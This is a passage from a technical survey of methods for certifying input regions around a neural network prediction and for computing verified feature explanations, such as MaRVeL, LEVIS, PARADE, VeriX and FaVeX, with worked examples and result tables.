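The verifier might also return (0.55, -0.5), which has the same margin and lies beyond the upper limit of x1 and the lower limit of x2. Freezing only the upper limit of x1 excludes both points. A minimal hitting set is a choice like this one, which uses as few limits as possible but includes at least one for every counterexample. Freezing all three limits that the points lie beyond would leave only the lower limit of x1 free, and the box could then reach an area of just 1.12. If the verifier had returned only (0.55, 0), which also has a margin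 of -0.1, the upper limit of x1 would have been the only one to freeze.

MaRVeL nevertheless freezes every implicated limit. Counterexamples tend to lie close together, so freezing as few limits as possible often leaves another one in the next candidate, and the search makes many verifier calls without proving anything new. When Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tried less restrictive rules with a one-hour timeout, the average width of the boxes was at most 80% of the average width from freezing every implicated limit.

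### When the final box is maximal

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen prove that, under four conditions, the final box is maximal, apart from sides that have reached the end of a feature's range. Their experiments relax most of these conditions.

| Condition of the theorem | What the implementation does |
|---|---|
| Each refutation freezes a minimal hitting set | Freezes every implicated limit |
| The steps are small enough | Uses a small constant step size |
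| The verifier is exact | Encodes at most 200 neurons per layer exactly and stops each program after 100 seconds |
| The search ends because every limit is frozen | Can also end after an hour, or when λ0 becomes very small |

The example shows why the steps have to be small. Freezing only the upper limit of x2 is a minimal choice, but it can lead to the box [-1, 0.4] × [-0.6, 0.4], where that limit could still rise to 0.6, because the proved box and the refuted one were far apart. With small steps, a frozen limit is already close to a counterexample.

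The partial encoding makes no difference on the smaller networks, which have 50 or 100 neurons per hidden layer. On the larger ones, MaRVeL relaxes the remaining neurons, so a lowest-margin input may violate the property only in the relaxed network. MaRVeL may then freeze a limit too early, but the final box is still safe.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen state that the 100-second limit doesn't affect soundness either. This requires accepting an unfinished program as a proof only when the solver's lower bound on the margin is positive, because the best input found so far gives just an upper bound.

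They give a weaker guarantee for the rule that freezes everything. Each refutation that freezes new limits finds at least one that is truly maximal, so the number of such refutations is a lower bound on the number of maximal limits. They call this bound very loose. Even the full theorem covers only maximality, not the size of the box. In the example, [-1, 0.5] × [-0.5, 0.5] would meet its guarantee, although a box with an area of almost 2 exists.

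### How much region MaRVeL gains

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen first tested MaRVeL on a network with two inputs and ten classes, small enough that a grid search could find the best box. Across 100 inputs, MaRVeL's boxes had 93% of the optimal average width. Two earlier methods, which follow the gradients of linear bounds, reached at most 26%. MaRVeL took 12.1 seconds per input on average, and the earlier methods took 7.8 seconds.

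In one of these runs, the reference input was (0.075, 0.93). The upper limit of x2 reached the end of its range, 1, at step 25. At step 89 the verifier returned the counterexample (0.88, 0.649), and MaRVeL froze the upper limit of x1 and the lower limit of x2. One step later, a second counterexample, (0.055, 0.649), froze the lower limit of x1, and the search ended with [0.065, 0.878] × [0.649, 1]. The optimal box's average width was only 7% larger. Nearly all of the 90 steps needed a proof, and only two produced counterexamples.

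On seven larger fully connected networks, MaRVeL's boxes were on average 5.1 times as wide as those of the earlier methods, and its search took 19.9 times as long. The inputs were digits, clothing images, colour photographs and PDF files that might contain malware. The table gives average widths and, for MaRVeL, the average time per input.

| Network | Best earlier box | Uniform ball, mixed-integer verifier | MaRVeL, stopped at first refutation | MaRVeL | Time |
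|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF files, 2 layers of 50 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 42 min |
| PDF files, 2 layers of 100 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 28 min |
| Digits, 2 layers of 50 | 0.027 | 0.073 | 0.172 | 0.196 | 42 min |
| Digits, 2 layers of 100 | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.093 | 0.10 | 33 min |
| Clothing, 2 layers of 50 | 0.030 | 0.066 | 0.147 | 0.191 | 47 min |
| Clothing, 2 layers of 250 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 22 min |
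| Photographs, 2 layers of 400 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.047 | 21 min |

Much of the gain comes from the verifier. On all seven networks, a plain bisection for the largest uniform ball with the mixed-integer verifier gives a wider region than the earlier methods' boxes. MaRVeL's boxes are between 1.3 and 3.1 times as wide as that ball. Across all 12 networks in the study, including five convolutional ones, they are 2.6 times as wide on average.

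To measure what refutations add, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen also ran a version that stops at the first one. Over the 12 networks, continuing past it made the boxes 1.8 times as wide on average, and the search took 34 minutes on average instead of 8. The average width gain depends heavily on two networks, where the factor was above 3, and on six of the 12 the gain was 30% or less. A version that kept running after refutations but froze nothing always used the full hour and gave almost the same boxes as stopping at the first refutation, so the extra width comes from the frozen limits rather than the extra time.

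A box that allows no change in one feature has zero volume, even if its average width is large. But interval widths do show which features matter. When Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen averaged each pixel's interval over 50 images, the earlier methods had their widest intervals in the background, while some of MaRVeL's widest were on the digit or garment.

### Moving the centre of a ball

If the reference input lies close to one boundary, any ball centred on it must be small, even when the other boundaries are far away. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shape of the ball but moves its centre, using counterexamples to set the radius and to decide where to move.

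One mixed-integer program finds the nearest counterexample to the current centre c, and its distance is the radius. A second program finds a directional counterexample, which is the first violating input along a given ray from c. Let d be the direction from the nearest counterexample to c, and q a direction at right angles to it. The second program searches along

c + k · (d · cos θ + q · sin θ), with k above 0,

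for the nearest violating input. An angle θ of 0° gives the side of the centre opposite the nearest counterexample, and 90° gives a perpendicular ray. Everything on the ray before the returned point is safe.

The first variant, LEVIS-α, collects pairs of such points on opposite sides of the centre, one pair for each input dimension. The average of all these points becomes the next centre, and the search stops when the radius hardly changes. In the two-input example, the nearest counterexample to (0, 0) can be (0.5, 0). No counterexample lies to the left, so the search uses the edge of the square, (-1, 0). The perpendicular rays end at (0, 1) and (0, -1). The next centre is the average of these four points, (-0.125, 0).

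| Round | Centre | Radius | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | (-0.125, 0) | 0.5625 | 1.27 |
| 2 | (-0.281, 0) | 0.641 | 1.64 |
| 3 | (-0.320, 0) | 0.660 | 1.74 |
| Limit | (-1/3, 0) | 2/3 | 1.78 |

The limit is the largest square that fits in the safe set. It still contains the reference input here, although the algorithm does not require this.

Each round solves two programs per input dimension, so a digit image with 784 pixels would need 1,568 programs per round. Chehade and colleagues recommend LEVIS-α for small, bounded spaces and report results for it only on a network with three inputs. This network predicts the output of three generators in a small power grid from the demand at three nodes, and the property requires those outputs to stay within the generators' limits. LEVIS-α found radii 3 to 9 times as large as those of two baselines, which were the exact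 ball around the original centre and a bound based on how fast the network's output can change.

They use the maximum norm, partly because they found that it gave the largest ball by volume. For this network, they report exact radii of 16.24 in the maximum norm, 28.12 in the Euclidean norm and 47.28 when the distance is the sum of the changes. These radii give a cube with a volume of about 34,000, a sphere of about 93,000 and an octahedron of about 141,000. The cube is therefore the smallest of the three, though the picture on which they base the claim may show a different trained network.

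### Uniting several balls

The second variant, LEVIS-β, keeps every ball it finds and returns their union, which can follow an irregular safe set more closely than a single ball. After finding each ball, it picks a new centre near the ball's surface in the search direction. If earlier balls cover that point, it moves the centre halfway towards the directional counterexample, and repeats until no earlier ball covers the centre. When a ball's radius becomes tiny, it restarts from a random safe point.

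Suppose LEVIS-β searches upwards from (0, 0) in the example. The directional counterexample is (0, 1). The first candidate centre, (0, 0.495), lies inside the first ball, so the search moves halfway from there to (0, 1), reaching (0, 0.7475). The ball there has a radius of 0.126 and adds an area of 0.06 to the first ball's area of 1.

Chehade and colleagues found the same decline in the power grid network. One run produced 52 balls with radii from 0.10 to 23.58 and a median of 0.42. Because the network has three inputs, the largest ball has about 180,000 times the volume of one with the median radius, so the smaller half of the balls adds almost nothing to the certified volume. On a digit classifier, most radii were below 0.07.

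The paper describes LEVIS-β as capturing the entire safe region, but its experiments report only the radii and the positions of the centres, not how much of the safe region the union of the balls covers. In the example, finitely many squares with horizontal and vertical sides can't exactly fill the slanted parts of the safe set. The gaps between balls matter far more in hundreds of dimensions.

### How exact is LEVIS?

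For the power grid networks, which have fewer than 100 neurons, Chehade and colleagues solve the nearest-counterexample program exactly, which proves each ball safe up to the solver's numerical tolerance. LEVIS-α is less certain to converge. According to the main theorem, for any bounded safe region, the ball converges to one that touches the boundary in at least two places. But the proof in the appendix covers only regions that are also convex, and the safe set of a ReLU network generally isn't. Chehade and colleagues acknowledge after the proof that the centre can oscillate forever between two convex parts joined by a bottleneck, though they conjecture that this is rare. Failure to converge doesn't make any ball unsafe, because each has its own proof.

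For the image classifiers, a faster approximate solver replaces the exact program, so the ball itself may not be safe. The solver writes a neuron's input as p - q, where p and q are non-negative and at least one of them is zero. The ReLU's output is then p, and no binary variables are needed. A nonlinear solver finds a locally nearest counterexample, and a small mixed-integer program then rechecks only the neurons where p and q are both zero. The answer is globally optimal only if the true nearest counterexample has the same active and inactive neurons as the one found.

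For the centre (-0.125, 0) from the first round above, the approximate solver could stop at (0.5, 0), where both neurons are clearly active. No small move from there finds a closer violation, and the second program has no neuron left to recheck. The reported radius would then be 0.625, but the true radius is 0.5625. The reported ball would contain (0.45, 0.6), where the margin is -0.05.

If the ball's radius is set by a counterexample that is not the nearest one, the radius is always too large, and the ball includes violations. An incomplete verifier with loose bounds makes the opposite error and certifies too small a region.

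The two-step strategy comes from *Globally Convergent Method for Optimal Control of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (Kazi, Thombre and Biegler, 2024). Leyffer (2025), in *A Globally Convergent Method for Computing B-stationary Points of Mathematical Programs*, uses "globally convergent" for convergence to a B-stationary point, from which no small permitted step improves the objective to first order. In this field, the phrase does not mean that a method finds the global optimum. *On Optimal Control of Hybrid Dynamical Systems using Complementarity Constraints* (2025) likewise uses its mixed-integer step to test for B-stationarity. The point (0.5, 0) passes this test but isn't the nearest counterexample.

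In the experiments, the approximate solver took 1.34 seconds instead of 10.48 on digits and 5.96 instead of 17.47 on colour photographs, with small optimality gaps of 0.004 and 0.0009. These are speedups of 7.8 and 2.9 times, but one version of the paper's abstract reports a speedup of up to 6 times and another up to 17 times. Most radii on digits were below 0.07, so if the gap is measured as a distance, 0.004 is about 6% or more of a typical radius. The digit network has a stated 894 neurons, but that total matches 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 and ten outputs, which leaves only 100 ReLUs.

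A search can still use the approximate solver safely if it checks the returned input on the network and treats that input's distance from the center only as an upper bound on the radius. One query to a complete verifier, on a ball with a slightly smaller radius, would then either certify that ball or return a closer counterexample.

### Shrinking a refuted box

MaRVeL needs a proof for nearly every step, and proofs usually take longer to find than counterexamples. A search can instead start with a box that is too large and cut it down until one proof succeeds. PARADE, from *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020), works this way, although it looks for regions where every input gets a chosen wrong class. An attack collects many adversarial examples, and PARADE fits a box around them. It then runs an incomplete verifier, which returns a linear lower bound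 on the score difference that must stay positive.

If the bound is negative somewhere in the box, PARADE cuts the box to reduce the shortfall to a fixed fraction of its previous size. It uses linear programming to find the cut that does this while keeping the largest sum of widths. It then recomputes the bound on the smaller box, where the relaxation is tighter. Eliminating the whole shortfall in one cut would guarantee a proof, but it would usually remove too much of the box because the cut would rely on the loose bound from the larger box.

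The same rule works for safe regions. On the box [-0.6, 0.6]² in the two-input example, the triangle relaxation gives the bound -0.2 - x1, which falls to -0.8 on the right-hand edge. Halving this shortfall lowers the upper limit of x1 to 0.2. On the smaller box, the bound becomes 0.04 - 0.8·x1, with a minimum of -0.12, and halving that shortfall lowers the limit to 0.125. The third bound has a minimum of 0.002, which proves the box safe. Removing the whole shortfall in the first step would have lowered the limit to -0.2 and excluded the reference input.

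| How the search shrinks [-0.6, 0.6]² | Largest box proved | Area |
|---|---|---|
| All sides equally, with the linear bound | Just inside [-1/3, 1/3]² | 0.44 |
| PARADE's rule, halving the shortfall | [-0.6, 0.125] × [-0.6, 0.6] | 0.87 |
| Exact counterexample with the smallest x1 | Just inside [-0.6, 0.4] × [-0.6, 0.6] | 1.2 |

A failed proof can guide a search if the verifier returns the bound that failed. The bound indicates which sides to cut, but not whether the part removed was unsafe. In this example, PARADE's rule removes a safe strip between 0.125 and 0.4, which a cut based on the exact counterexample would have kept.

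Dimitrov and colleagues compared PARADE with equal shrinking on 194 regions from five image classifiers, counting a region as a success if it held more than 1,000 distinct images. PARADE succeeded on 193 and equal shrinking on 141. On the largest network, with about 62,000 neurons, the median region held 10^573 images with PARADE and 10^380 with equal shrinking, and PARADE took about two minutes. They also gave PARADE and one of the earlier gradient methods the same 84 starting boxes and about 200 seconds each. The median volume was 10^184 for PARADE and 10^46 for the gradient method. On two digit networks, however, the first linear bound was so loose that PARADE made no progress until equal shrinking had reduced the box.

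Another way to shrink a refuted region is to fix some features. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) took clusters of similar, equally labelled inputs as candidate regions and checked them with Reluplex. On a collision avoidance network with five inputs, Reluplex found counterexamples in six clusters. The network's developers considered a counterexample relevant only if its heading and the two aircraft's speeds matched those of nearby, correctly classified inputs. *DeepSafe* therefore fixed these three features, once at the values of the cluster's centre and once at the most common values in the cluster, and let the other two vary. Reluplex then proved two of the six clusters safe on these slices. A slice has no volume in the full input space, so the proofs do not cover even slight changes in heading or speed.

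## Finding which input features can vary without changing the prediction

*DeepSafe* certified two regions by fixing three features and letting the other two vary. A region like this can also explain a prediction, because if the predicted class stays the same however most of the features vary, the few fixed features are enough to account for it. To find such a region, the user sets one limit on how far any feature can vary, and the search identifies which features can vary within that limit without changing the prediction.

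### Robust explanations

Given a reference input and a limit ε, a robust explanation is a set of features that, when fixed at their reference values, guarantee the same prediction even if all the other features change by up to ε at once. Some papers call this an abductive or sufficient explanation. It corresponds to a certified box in which each free feature ranges from ε below its reference value to ε above, and each fixed feature has an interval of zero width. A general box search such as MaRVeL chooses a lower and an upper limit for each feature, while a search for a robust explanation only chooses whether to fix each feature or leave it free.

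The set of all features is always a robust explanation, but a useless one, because no feature can vary. Researchers therefore look for a minimal explanation, which loses its guarantee if you remove any feature from it.

In the two-input example with reference input (0, 0) and a limit of 0.8, x2 can vary while x1 stays at 0, because the margin is 1 - |x2|, which is at least 0.2. If x1 varies instead and x2 stays at 0, the box contains (0.8, 0), where the margin is -0.6, so x1 has to stay fixed. The only minimal explanation is therefore {x1}. With a limit below 0.5, the whole ball is safe and the explanation is empty. With a limit of 1, x2 can reach the tie at (0, 1), so both features have to stay fixed.

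Early work on formal explanations let free features take any value. In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use a small classifier to show that limiting how far features can change can shorten an explanation. The classifier predicts class 1 if x1 is strictly between 0 and 2 and 4·x1 is at least x2 + x3. At the input (1, 1, 1), an explanation without this limit needs all three features, because x2 or x3 alone can grow until the second condition fails. If the changes can add up to at most 1, fixing x1 is enough.

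On images, an explanation can include pixels that a person would ignore. In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) explain why a network classifies a handwritten digit as a 2. The explanation contains much of the white stroke and some black background pixels. They suggest that the network needs the dark pixels on the left and in the middle to rule out a 0 or a 3.

### One query per feature

VeriX finds a minimal explanation by deletion. It starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time.

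```
free  = { }
fixed = { }

for each feature i, in a chosen order:
    query the box where i and the features in free vary
    if the answer is "proved":      put i into free
    if it is a counterexample:      put i into fixed, store the counterexample
    if it is "unknown":             put i into fixed   <- safe, but perhaps unnecessary

return fixed
```

Wu, Wu and Barrett illustrate this with nine features. The verifier proves the queries for features 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 9 and refutes those for 4, 5 and 8. The explanation is {4, 5, 8}, and VeriX also returns a counterexample for each of these features without extra computation. Each counterexample is a counterfactual, a concrete input that shows how the prediction could have been different.

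The algorithm never has to test a feature twice. Suppose the verifier finds that feature 4 can't be freed and returns a counterexample in which only features 1 to 4 have changed. The set of free features only grows after that, so the counterexample lies in every later box where feature 4 is also free. Feature 4 therefore has to stay fixed in the final explanation.

If the verifier answers "unknown", it returns no counterexample, so it might have been safe to let the feature vary. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that keeping features fixed when their queries time out still gives a robust explanation, though it may not be minimal.

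Even a counterexample shows only that a feature must stay fixed while the features already freed remain free. In the two-input example, if the reference input moves to (-0.5, 0) and the limit stays at 0.8, the margin is at least 0.4 when only x1 varies and at least 0.7 when only x2 varies. But when both vary, the box contains (0.3, 0.8), where the margin is -0.1. Deletion frees whichever feature it tests first and fixes the other, so both {x1} and {x2} are minimal explanations.

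The counterexample (0.3, 0.8) differs from the reference input in x1 and x2, so every explanation must fix at least one of them. More generally, Huang and Marques-Silva define a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features that can change the prediction when all other features are fixed. They prove that the minimal explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, meaning the minimal sets that contain at least one feature from each.

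### What the robustness tool must provide

Huang and Marques-Silva show that deletion works with any robustness tool that has three properties.

| Property | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The user can fix chosen features at their reference values | The search cannot ask the right question |
| Every adversarial example that the tool reports is real | The search fixes features unnecessarily |
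| If an adversarial example exists, the tool reports one | The search frees features that are not safe to free |

They relax the last property for timeouts by treating a timeout as an adversarial example. They could not treat an attack that finds nothing this way, because the search could then not free any feature safely.

The experiments tested the method on the 45 collision avoidance networks, using the verifier Marabou. These networks have five input features, so each explanation took five queries, each limited to 80 minutes. Earlier formal methods could explain networks with about 20 ReLUs, whereas these have 300. Explanations with a distance limit of 0.1 took longer to compute than those with 0.05, because the verifier had to search a larger box.

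### Choosing the order and testing in batches

It is best to test the least important features first, so that as many as possible become free before the search reaches one that it must fix. The original VeriX ranks features by how much the network's confidence changes when each one is set to zero or inverted. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeriX+, which ranks them using bound propagation instead. For each feature, VeriX+ computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score when only that feature varies within the limit, and it tests the features with the highest bounds first.

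In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2026), De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban present FaVeX, a tool that instead ranks features by a lower bound on the margin, because the margin also depends on the other classes' scores. They compared the orders using the same search algorithm and verifier. The table gives the average number of fixed features, so smaller is better.

| Images and network | VeriX | VeriX+ | FaVeX, interval bounds | FaVeX, tighter bounds |
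|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 20 ReLUs | 91 | 72 | 71 | 80 |
| Traffic signs, 20 ReLUs | 737 | 357 | 356 | 352 |
| Traffic signs, 100 ReLUs | 852 | 290 | 287 | 287 |
| Colour photographs, 100 ReLUs | 311 | 223 | 221 | 204 |

Most of the improvement comes from using bounds at all. Tighter bounds help on colour photographs but make the explanations larger on digits.

VeriX+ also reduces the number of queries by testing features in batches. It splits the features into two halves and checks whether all the features in the first half can vary at once. If the verifier proves they can, a single query frees that half. If not, VeriX+ splits the half again. A counterexample shows that the features in a batch can't all be free, but not which ones to fix.

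VeriX+ needs only two queries if every feature turns out to be free, but about 1.5 queries per feature if they all have to stay fixed. For 1,024 features, that is 1,535 queries, compared with 1,024 when testing features one at a time. Testing in batches therefore saves queries only when the explanation is fairly small.

Within each query, VeriX+ checks the class with the next-highest score first, since a single counterexample ends the query. This and the other changes made explanations up to 38% smaller on traffic signs and cut the time to compute them by up to 90% on digits. VeriX+ can also use QuickXplain, an older divide-and-conquer algorithm that tends to give smaller explanations but takes longer than checking features in batches.

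### Letting undecided features vary

On larger networks, the verifier fails to decide most of the difficult queries. De Palma and colleagues applied the standard definition to convolutional networks, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. They found no counterexamples for any of the images, even though some explanations took hours.

The standard search causes part of this problem. After an "unknown", it fixes the feature again, so the next box has only one more free feature than the last box the verifier proved. Such a box is often too large to prove but too small for an attack to find a violation, as happens with the intermediate radii in a radius search. The search then sends the verifier a similar query for every remaining feature.

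FaVeX instead lets undecided features vary in all later queries. It sorts the features into three sets:

- invariants, which the verifier has proved safe to free,
- counterfactuals, for which the verifier has found a counterexample, and
- unknowns, for which it has found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

Each new query lets three groups of features vary: those already found to be invariant, those for which the verifier returned "unknown", and the feature under test. The box therefore keeps growing even after an "unknown". A larger box contains every input in the smaller one, so its lowest margin is the same or lower, and an attack has more features to change. Eventually violations become easy to find.

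For example, suppose the margin starts at 1 and freeing each of 100 features can lower it by 0.02. A box is then unsafe once 50 features are free. Suppose also the verifier proves that boxes with up to 30 free features are safe, finds counterexamples in boxes with 55 or more, and times out in between.

| Search | Invariants | Unknowns | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30 | 70 | 0 |
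| FaVeX | 30 | 24 | 46 |

For each of the last 70 features, the standard search tests a box with 31 free features and times out. FaVeX times out on only 24 of them. Every box it tests after that has 55 free features, and the verifier finds a counterexample in each. Both searches fix all 70 features, although a search with a complete verifier would fix only 51.

De Palma and colleagues found a similar pattern on real networks. Their smaller convolutional network has 24,600 ReLUs for colour photographs and fewer for digits, which are smaller images. Their larger one has about 230,000. The table gives averages over ten images for the smaller network and only three for the larger one.

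| Images and network | Definition | Features fixed | Counterfactuals | Unknowns | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, smaller | Standard | 248 | 0 | 248 | 2,690 s |
| | FaVeX | 255 | 160 | 94 | 613 s |
| Photographs, smaller | Standard | 461 | 0 | 461 | 8,984 s |
| | FaVeX | 462 | 210 | 252 | 1,151 s |
| Digits, larger | Standard | 452 | 0 | 452 | 14,318 s |
| | FaVeX | 457 | 207 | 249 | 4,447 s |
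| Photographs, larger | Standard | 731 | 0 | 731 | 25,487 s |
| | FaVeX | 733 | 467 | 266 | 6,533 s |

The search was three to eight times as fast because a query ends as soon as an attack succeeds, and the explanations grew by less than 3%. An explanation that contains 457 of a digit's 784 pixels is hard to interpret. The counterfactuals are a smaller set, and on one digit De Palma and colleagues found that they pointed to a recognisable change into another shape.

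### What a FaVeX counterexample proves

A counterexample from FaVeX proves less than one from VeriX. It shows only that a feature can't vary together with the invariants and all the unknowns, so the feature might still be safe to vary if the unknowns stay fixed. In the example with 100 features, any one of the 46 counterfactuals could be safe to vary along with the 30 invariants.

De Palma and colleagues call the result a verifier-optimal explanation and define it by three conditions:

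- The verifier proves the box in which the invariants vary, and can't prove it if any other feature varies too.
- The verifier can't decide the box in which the invariants and the unknowns vary.
- If any counterfactual feature also varies in that second box, the verifier finds a counterexample.

With a complete verifier there are no unknowns, so the definition reduces to that of a minimal explanation.

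The FaVeX paper states that FaVeX always returns such an explanation, but the paper's worked example does not meet the first condition. The example explains a breast cancer classifier with nine features. The standard search frees features 1 to 5 and feature 8, finds a counterexample for feature 6, and times out on features 7 and 9. FaVeX leaves feature 7 free after the timeout and then finds counterexamples for features 8 and 9. Its invariants are therefore features 1 to 5, although the verifier can also prove the box that adds feature 8. The explanation is still correct but has one more feature than necessary. FaVeX could fix this by testing the other features again with only the invariants free, but this would take more queries.

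### Reusing branches and earlier attacks

FaVeX also saves time in three ways, under either definition. It starts by testing features in batches, as VeriX+ does, but gives each batch only a tenth of the time limit. Once it finds a feature it cannot free, it tests the remaining features one at a time. It tests the least important features first, so another long run of free features is unlikely after that point.

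When a query ends, FaVeX also stores the combinations of neuron signs at the leaves of the search tree, and the next query starts from these branches instead of the whole box. Unlike the conflict reuse in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, this also works when the box grows, because FaVeX carries over only the splits and computes new bounds for every branch.

Finally, FaVeX looks for new counterexamples near the points that earlier attacks reached. An attack that fails still returns the input with the lowest margin it found. When FaVeX frees another feature, it keeps the other features at that input's values and varies only the new one, so the search covers one dimension however many features are free. For example, with the reference input (-0.5, 0) and a limit of 0.8, the lowest-margin input the attack finds after FaVeX frees x2 is (-0.5, 0.8), with a margin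 of 0.7. When FaVeX next frees x1, it varies only x1 from that point and reaches the counterexample (0.3, 0.8).

De Palma and colleagues measured each addition separately. The table uses the standard definition for the traffic signs and the verifier-optimal one for the digits.

| Method | Traffic signs, 100 ReLUs | Digits, smaller convolutional network | Counterfactuals on digits |
|---|---|---|---|
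| One feature at a time | 688 s | 1,165 s | 129 |
| Batches | 477 s | 1,027 s | 134 |
| Batches and branch reuse | 275 s | 1,041 s | 135 |
| The same, with attacks near earlier points | 55 s | 728 s | 158 |
| The same, with the switch to single features | 30 s | 613 s | 160 |

The attacks near earlier points gave the largest speedup on both networks. Branch reuse helped only on the small one. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the larger network's many neurons, which make a split from one query unlikely to help with the next. On the largest digit network, using batches alone took 9,165 seconds, while testing features one at a time took 7,980, because the explanations were so large.

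The gains were smaller on colour photographs. For the smaller convolutional network, FaVeX was only 11% faster than testing one feature at a time and found almost the same number of counterexamples.

### Explaining a smaller network first

Another way to save time is to make each query easier. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) merges neurons that behave similarly and runs the queries on the resulting smaller network. For each class, the smaller network returns a range that contains the original network's score. If the range for the predicted class stays above all the others, the explanation also holds for the original network.

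If the ranges overlap, however, the original network may still be robust, so a failed query on the smaller network only means "unknown". The method then restores some of the merged neurons and tries to remove more features from the explanation, repeating these steps until the explanation is minimal for the original network too. The user can stop early with a correct but larger explanation. Bassan and colleagues report that the method gave smaller explanations in less time than earlier verification-based methods. *FAME* (2026) similarly computes explanations from incomplete bounds.

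### Minimal explanations and smallest explanations

A minimal explanation may be much larger than the smallest one. In an additive network, which sums a separate function of each feature, the smallest one is easy to find. Suppose the margin is 1 and four features can lower it by at most 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The search can free them in this order as long as the total reduction stays below 1. The first three add up to 0.9, so only the last feature has to stay fixed.

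Deletion in the opposite order frees the feature with a loss of 0.6, keeps the 0.5 feature fixed, frees the 0.3 feature, and keeps the 0.1 feature fixed because freeing it would cause a tie. The resulting explanation fixes two features and is also minimal.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports that additive networks need only a logarithmic number of verifier queries, rather than an exponential number. Each query also involves only a small network with a single input. The method still needs a complete verifier, so it is subject to the usual timeouts and numerical tolerances. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives a linear number of queries as the worst case for these networks.

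They also prove that this advantage disappears once features interact, even if each part of the network depends on only a small, fixed number of them. Finding the smallest explanation then takes exponentially many verification queries in the worst case, under standard assumptions in complexity theory. To avoid this, Refaeli and colleagues use a stricter definition of an explanation, under which a shared feature can take a different value in each part of the network. In their example, two parts share feature 2, and the parts' scores add up to 1 whichever value the feature takes, so it can vary without changing the prediction. If the feature could take the worst value for each part separately, the total would be -4, so an explanation that leaves feature 2 free does not meet the stricter definition.

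In return, the search can bound each part separately and choose the features with a single mixed-integer program. The explanations were often much smaller than those from ordinary deletion, even though they meet a stricter requirement.

### Widening the fixed features into intervals

A robust explanation that fixes any feature describes a region with no volume, like the slices in *DeepSafe*. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* starts from a minimal explanation and widens the range of values for each fixed feature as far as it can without changing the prediction. For a numerical feature, it raises the upper limit in small steps or by binary search, then lowers the lower limit. For a categorical feature, such as the colour of a car, it tries to add one value at a time. Each attempt requires a query to the oracle.

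One of the paper's examples is a formula for student grades. The final score is the higher of the mark for an optional project and a weighted average of 30% quiz, 60% exam and 10% homework. A student with 5 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on the homework and 8 on the project gets a B, which requires a score of at least 7 and below 9. A minimal explanation fixes the quiz mark at 5 and the project mark at 8. The inflated explanation shows much more about what the grade depends on, because it allows any quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and any project mark from 7 to 8.8, in steps of 0.2.

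In the two-input example, the explanation {x1} fixes x1 and lets x2 range from -0.8 to 0.8, which gives a line segment. The search can then widen the range of x1 down to -1 and up to just below 0.2, where x1 + x2 reaches 1. This turns the segment into a box with an area of 1.92, larger than the box that MaRVeL's steps reached in the same example.

The paper's experiments cover random forests on 38 datasets, not neural networks. Computing an inflated explanation took 7 seconds on average and 144 seconds on the slowest dataset. Random forests compare each feature with a limited set of thresholds, so the search has only finitely many intervals to try.

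### Generalising from a proof by interpolation

All the methods so far propose a region and then check it with the verifier. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the region from a single proof, using Craig interpolation, a method from logic that works on two formulas that contradict each other.

Formula A states that the input equals the reference input. Formula B describes the network and the allowed inputs, and states that the prediction is a different class. No input satisfies both, and a solver proves this. From the proof, the solver computes an interpolant, which is a third formula with three properties:

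- It follows from A, so the reference input satisfies it.
- It contradicts B, so the network predicts the original class for every allowed input that satisfies it.
- It contains only variables that A and B share, which are the input features.

The interpolant therefore describes a certified region around the reference input. In the two-input example, one possible interpolant describes only the point (0, 0). Another describes the whole safe set by requiring x1 + x2, x1 - x2 and 2·x1 to all be below 1. Unlike a box, an interpolant can follow the slanted edges of the safe set because it can relate features to each other.

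The region depends on how the solver builds the interpolant from the proof. Labbaf and colleagues tried five algorithms, and the most conservative one always returned just the reference input. They compared a less conservative one with deletion and with interval explanations, which they adapted to neural networks using Marabou. They used a network with 50 hidden neurons that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 features.

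| Method | Solver calls | Time | Features that can vary | Conditions in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal explanation | 13 | 0.08 s | 38% | 8 |
| Minimal explanation, widened into intervals | 40 | 0.53 s | 79% | 9 |
| Interpolation | 1 | 0.04 s | 100% | 51 |

Interpolation is the fastest method and lets every feature vary, but the 51 inequalities it produced in one setting are hard to read. Labbaf and colleagues can remove the redundant ones, which left about 4 in that setting but raised the time from 0.04 to 17 seconds. On a digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons, this step did not finish within the time limit.

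The regions are also hard to compare because those from interpolation usually overlap with the interval boxes without either containing the other, and Labbaf and colleagues do not report volumes. But if interpolation starts from an interval box instead of a single point, the new region always contains the box, and in their tests it was strictly larger.

On larger images, VeriX's running time rose steeply, while interpolation's stayed fairly stable because it still needed only one solver call. On deeper networks, interpolation slowed down more than VeriX did. Interpolation uses a general solver for logic and arithmetic, which lacks the specialised methods of a neural network verifier. The solver must also produce a detailed proof, so a faster verifier that only returns "proved" can't simply replace it.

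### What is provable for Boolean functions

For functions that take bits as input and output one bit, researchers have proved how much an oracle helps a search. The equivalent of a robust explanation is a certificate, a set of input bits whose values determine the output however the other bits change. A function's certificate complexity k is the number of bits a certificate needs in the worst case. A label query runs the function on one complete input, as an attack does with a network.

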